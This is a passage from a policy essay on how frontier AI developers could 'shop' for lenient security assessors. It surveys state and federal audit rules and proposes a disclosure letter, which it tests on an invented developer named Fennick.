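AB 1405 has the more detailed conflict rules. An auditor may not examine a system it helped to design. People working on an audit may not look for a job with the client until their part in it is over, and those who held a relevant job there in the previous 12 months may not take part. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from joining the client for a year after the audit. Without that rule, they can apply for a job there as soon as their work on the audit ends, so the hope of being hired can still influence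 the report.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards. This spares them from following two sets of rules, but two auditors competing for the same developer could work under different rules.

The auditor must list the limits of its work, including anything in scope that it didn't assess and any gaps in its access. This list would help readers notice a narrow audit, but the report goes to the client and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The public register describes the auditors and their methods without naming their clients, so an outsider couldn't learn from it that a developer had just dismissed its auditor.

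### Connecticut, Virginia and Congress

Connecticut has a pilot programme in which a state department may approve up to five IVOs. AI Frontiers reports that certification by an IVO would help a company in court but not fully protect it from liability, and that companies would typically choose and pay the IVO. A company could therefore look for the most lenient approved IVO, though the state could limit this by refusing to approve lax ones.

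Virginia has only ordered a study of how to license IVOs. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators there to consider a bill in early 2027 (*These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*).

In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other sponsors on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would have required the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs that report to federal overseers. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, the research institute Miles Brundage founded, praised its "strong auditing provisions" but wanted further improvements. Reporting to an overseer has an advantage over a confidential letter because the developer can't keep a bad report to itself, but developers would typically still have chosen and paid the IVO.

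Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two rivals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The revised FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act both rely on IVOs, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

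The choice of IVO would matter most under the MONITOR Act, because a developer would need approval before releasing a model. An unfavourable report could then delay a product worth far more than the IVO's fee. Under the SAFE AI Act, a developer couldn't dismiss the government's evaluators, although it could still lobby the agency that employs them. Most of that bill's measures would take 18 months to start, and Congress hasn't passed any of the three bills.

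### The White House deadline

Six companies have pledged to the White House that they will hire an external auditor. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House body called the SI Force has set a deadline of 31 December 2026. The pledge could bring in outside auditors a year before the Illinois law does.

A developer can meet a hiring deadline by signing a contract, whatever the auditor later finds. If it hires an auditor by December and replaces it in February, it has still met the deadline. The short deadline also favours assessors that the developer already knows. That may be good for competence, but the deadline leaves little time to compare candidates or negotiate the right to speak publicly if the work ends early.

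The White House could close part of this gap by also asking each company which auditor it hired, who can dismiss that auditor, and whether the first auditor finished the work. The answers would reveal nothing about the company's defences.

### Safeguards proposed outside the law

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed protecting auditors' independence by having auditors and developers disclose their financial relationships and making people wait before moving between the two. They also suggested exploring ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the client. Their most direct answer to opinion shopping is standard contract terms. If every assessor asks for the same access and the same right to publish, a developer can't get easier terms by going elsewhere.

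Even under standard terms, two assessors may disagree about whether a weakness is serious, and the developer can hire the one who thinks it isn't.

The same proposal defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. A letter that states the level would let readers notice if a developer had moved to a less demanding audit.

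AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's independence, access and transparency. It is useful for describing a single assessment, but an assessor could meet every condition and still be the fourth one the developer had tried. To guard against opinion shopping, the letter would also need to cover the developer's earlier engagements.

A developer could also set up an internal audit function, with employees who check its risk management and report to the board instead of to the managers they are examining. These employees would know about engagements that outsiders never hear of. They could log every assessor the company had approached and warn the board when managers wanted to replace one.

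Internal auditors still depend on the company for their salaries, and their reports normally stay inside it. These auditors protect against managers who shop for a lenient assessor without the board's knowledge, but not against a board that wants one too. An outside assessor could check the internal auditors' log of engagements against contracts and payments, which would make it harder for the company to leave one out.

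### What the letter could disclose

The letter needs to show how the developer obtained its conclusion. Six items would cover most of what an outsider would want to know.

| Item | What the letter states | Who confirms it |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | Its name and how many years in a row it has done the work | Assessor |
| Appointment | Who chose the assessor and who can dismiss it | Board |
| Predecessor | Its name, when and how its work ended, and the reason the developer gives | Predecessor, by answering "agree", "disagree" or "decline to answer" |
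| Unfinished work | How many engagements in the past two years ended without a signed report | Board, from the internal auditors' log |
| Scope | How many areas the assessor examined this year and last, and whether any omission could change the conclusion | Assessor |
| Fees | The share of the assessor's income that comes from this developer | Assessor |

US rules already require something like the third item from listed companies, which must report a change of auditor and ask the former auditor to comment. The fourth item goes further than those rules, because a developer can abandon a voluntary assessment without its absence being obvious.

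The fourth item works only with an agreed definition of when an engagement begins. Otherwise, a developer could call the first attempt a "readiness review" and leave it out. A workable rule is that an engagement begins when the assessor signs a contract or first receives non-public information for the assessment, whichever comes first. It remains unfinished until the assessor signs a report. Unfinished work that is on schedule would go on a separate line, so that readers don't mistake it for a failure.

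The letter can give the fee share as a range, such as "under 5 per cent" or "over 30 per cent", to protect the assessor's business information. The share should count fees for consulting as well as assessment. A nonprofit that takes no fee should instead say whether it is negotiating for further access.

The previous assessor can answer only if its contract allows it to. A developer need not give a security assessor as much freedom to speak as OpenAI gave Apollo Research. The contract could allow the assessor only to confirm that the engagement took place, say how it ended, and state whether it agrees with the developer's explanation. Stating only whether it agrees would also carry less risk of a libel suit than giving a full account of the dispute.

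### Testing the letter on an invented developer

Suppose an AI developer called Fennick hires Assessor A in 2027. Assessor A examines ten areas of how Fennick protects its model weights and concludes that Fennick meets level 3 on RAND's scale. In March 2028, Assessor A begins a second assessment. In May it shows Fennick a draft concluding that Fennick no longer meets level 3, because researchers can now copy an unreleased model without a second person's approval.

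Fennick's managers reply that their monitoring would catch any misuse. Assessor A isn't convinced. Fennick dismisses A, hires Assessor B and leaves two areas out of the new contract, including researchers' access to unreleased models. In September, B writes that the protections it examined meet level 3. An ordinary letter would accurately give B's name, the date and that conclusion.

The next table shows what Fennick would have to add, and the same items for a developer that changed assessors at the planned end of a contract.

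| Item | Fennick | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor | B, first year | B, first year |
| Appointment | The head of security chose B and can dismiss it | A board committee chose B and can dismiss it |
| Predecessor | A, dismissed in May 2028 for "a better fit with our schedule"; A disagrees | A, contract ended as planned; A agrees |
| Unfinished work | One engagement | None |
| Scope | Eight areas, down from ten; the omissions could change the conclusion | Ten areas, as before |
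| Fees | Over 30 per cent of B's income | Under 5 per cent of B's income |

A reader would have good reason to doubt Fennick's letter, even though B may have done honest work. The reader still wouldn't know what A had found, or even that it concerned researchers' access, and couldn't tell who was right. Fennick's monitoring might be as good as its managers believe, in which case A was too strict.

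But a large customer or an insurer would know enough to make a contract depend on an assessment of the two missing areas, or to ask to read A's draft under a confidentiality agreement. B would also learn that it had a predecessor. Before agreeing to leave anything out, it could ask A why the work had ended.

The letter might also change what Fennick does in May. With an ordinary letter, Fennick can replace A for little more than another fee. If Fennick knows it will have to publish A's disagreement, it may prefer to add the second approval and ask A to test it. The assessment would take longer, but Fennick would get a clean letter from A and better security.

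Fennick could try to avoid this by dismissing A before A writes a draft. The letter would still show one unfinished engagement, although A would have less to disagree with. Fennick could also publish no letter. Disclosure is voluntary, so customers, insurers or governments would have to insist on a letter to prevent that.

### What an attacker could learn

If a developer's disagreement with its assessor is public, a thief might infer that the assessor may have found a weakness, and target that developer. The thief could also infer from the date of the assessor's dismissal that the weakness was recent and perhaps still there.

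This risk is probably small for most of the items. Knowing the assessor's name, the fee share or who made the appointment doesn't help anyone break in, though a thief who knew the name might try to steal the assessor's files. Developers have also voluntarily disclosed more alarming facts, as Anthropic did about its own security in August.

Disclosing the scope needs more care, because if Fennick wrote that B had not examined researchers' access, it would reveal the weak spot. The letter could instead give only the number of areas and B's opinion on whether the missing ones might change its conclusion. Readers would lose some detail, but they would still know that the scope had shrunk and whether B thought that mattered.

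A developer could also delay the predecessor's answer while it repairs the problem. The delay needs a fixed limit, perhaps 90 days, because otherwise a developer could keep claiming that the repairs were unfinished. Even with that limit, customers may sign contracts before seeing the answer. One solution is to hold back the whole letter until the delay ends, so that nobody relies on a clean conclusion before seeing how the developer got it.

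### Innocent changes

Developers can have good reasons to replace an assessor. It may have been slow or expensive, or its best people may have left. If readers treat every change as suspicious, developers will keep poor assessors to avoid questions.

The former assessor's answer should reduce this problem. Suppose developers replace 20 assessors, 15 for innocent reasons and five to get a more favourable opinion. A reader who knows only that a developer changed assessors would put the chance of opinion shopping at 25 per cent. Now suppose the former assessor agrees with the stated reason in 14 of the innocent cases and, to avoid a quarrel, in two of the other five.

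| Predecessor's answer | Changes | Opinion shopping | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees | 16 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Disagrees or declines to answer | 4 | 3 | 75% |

Most of the innocent developers would face less suspicion than if readers knew only that they had changed assessors. One would be worse off, perhaps because its former assessor resented losing the work. It could defend itself by asking a third assessor to review the disputed point, or by showing that the new assessment covered at least as much as the old one.

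Contracts with a fixed end date would also help readers tell planned changes from early ones.

### Pressure that leaves no trace

Suppose Fennick keeps Assessor A but persuades it to soften the draft by hinting that next year's contract is in doubt. The letter would show an assessor in its second year, no predecessor, no unfinished work and the same ten areas. It would look better than the letter of the developer that changed assessors as planned. Disclosure might even encourage such pressure, since it would attract less attention than replacing the assessor.

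The fee share helps readers a little, because it shows how much the assessor stands to lose. The name of the person who can dismiss the assessor helps too. But many assessors with a large client will never have yielded to that client, and readers can't tell them apart from those that have.

A record of drafts would be stronger evidence. The letter could state whether the overall conclusion changed after the developer first saw a draft, and whether the assessor received new evidence or tested a fix in between. A change without new evidence or a tested fix would look suspicious. However, the assessor would have to report that it had given in to the developer, and only someone with access to the working papers could check its account. A developer could also threaten to switch assessors before any draft existed, and the effect of that threat would not appear in the record.

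### Confidential notice to a regulator

A regulator could receive the details that are too sensitive for the letter. If an engagement ended early, the developer and the assessor would each have to send the regulator a notice within a few days. Each notice would explain why the work had stopped, what the assessor had found so far and whether the developer had refused it access. The notices should be separate because the developer and the assessor would negotiate a joint one, just as they negotiate the letter.

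The regulator could then ask the new assessor to examine the disputed point, or send its own staff to do so. If the regulator found that the developer had dismissed an honest assessor to hide a serious weakness, it would need the power to order a repair or impose a penalty, much as Gujarat's regulator could close a factory.

Illinois already has some of the rules it would need to collect confidential reports of unfinished audits. Under its Act, developers submit summaries of some risk assessments through a confidential channel. The Act also exempts auditors' working papers and unredacted audit reports from the state's public records law if officials obtain them. But the developer only has to send the state the redacted report, and the auditor doesn't have to send anything. The Illinois General Assembly could add a duty to report unfinished audits. The state's emergency management agency must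 publish a report by January 2029 that includes any changes it recommends to the Act, and this may be the legislature's first formal prompt to consider such a duty.

California could require registered auditors to tell the state agency when a client ends an audit early. AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further independence standards for these auditors, which might include such a duty. Accountants who follow their own profession's rules might be exempt from that standard, so the legislature may have to write the duty into the law itself. AB 1405 also bars audit firms from preventing employees from reporting misconduct to the state. A similar rule could bar developers from using contracts to stop assessors from notifying the regulator.

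A file of unrepaired weaknesses at several developers would be a valuable target for attackers. The regulator could reduce the danger by keeping only a short notice and reading the draft on the developer's premises. Illinois already lets developers require their auditors to work that way. The regulator could also publish how many engagements ended early each year, but with so few developers, people might guess which one was responsible.

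An assessor that has given in to a developer won't tell even a regulator. To find such cases, the regulator would have to repeat a random sample of assessments, as the researchers did in Gujarat. One disagreement would prove little, but if an assessor's conclusions were regularly more favourable than those of the teams that repeated its work, the regulator would have reason to ask for the assessor's drafts.
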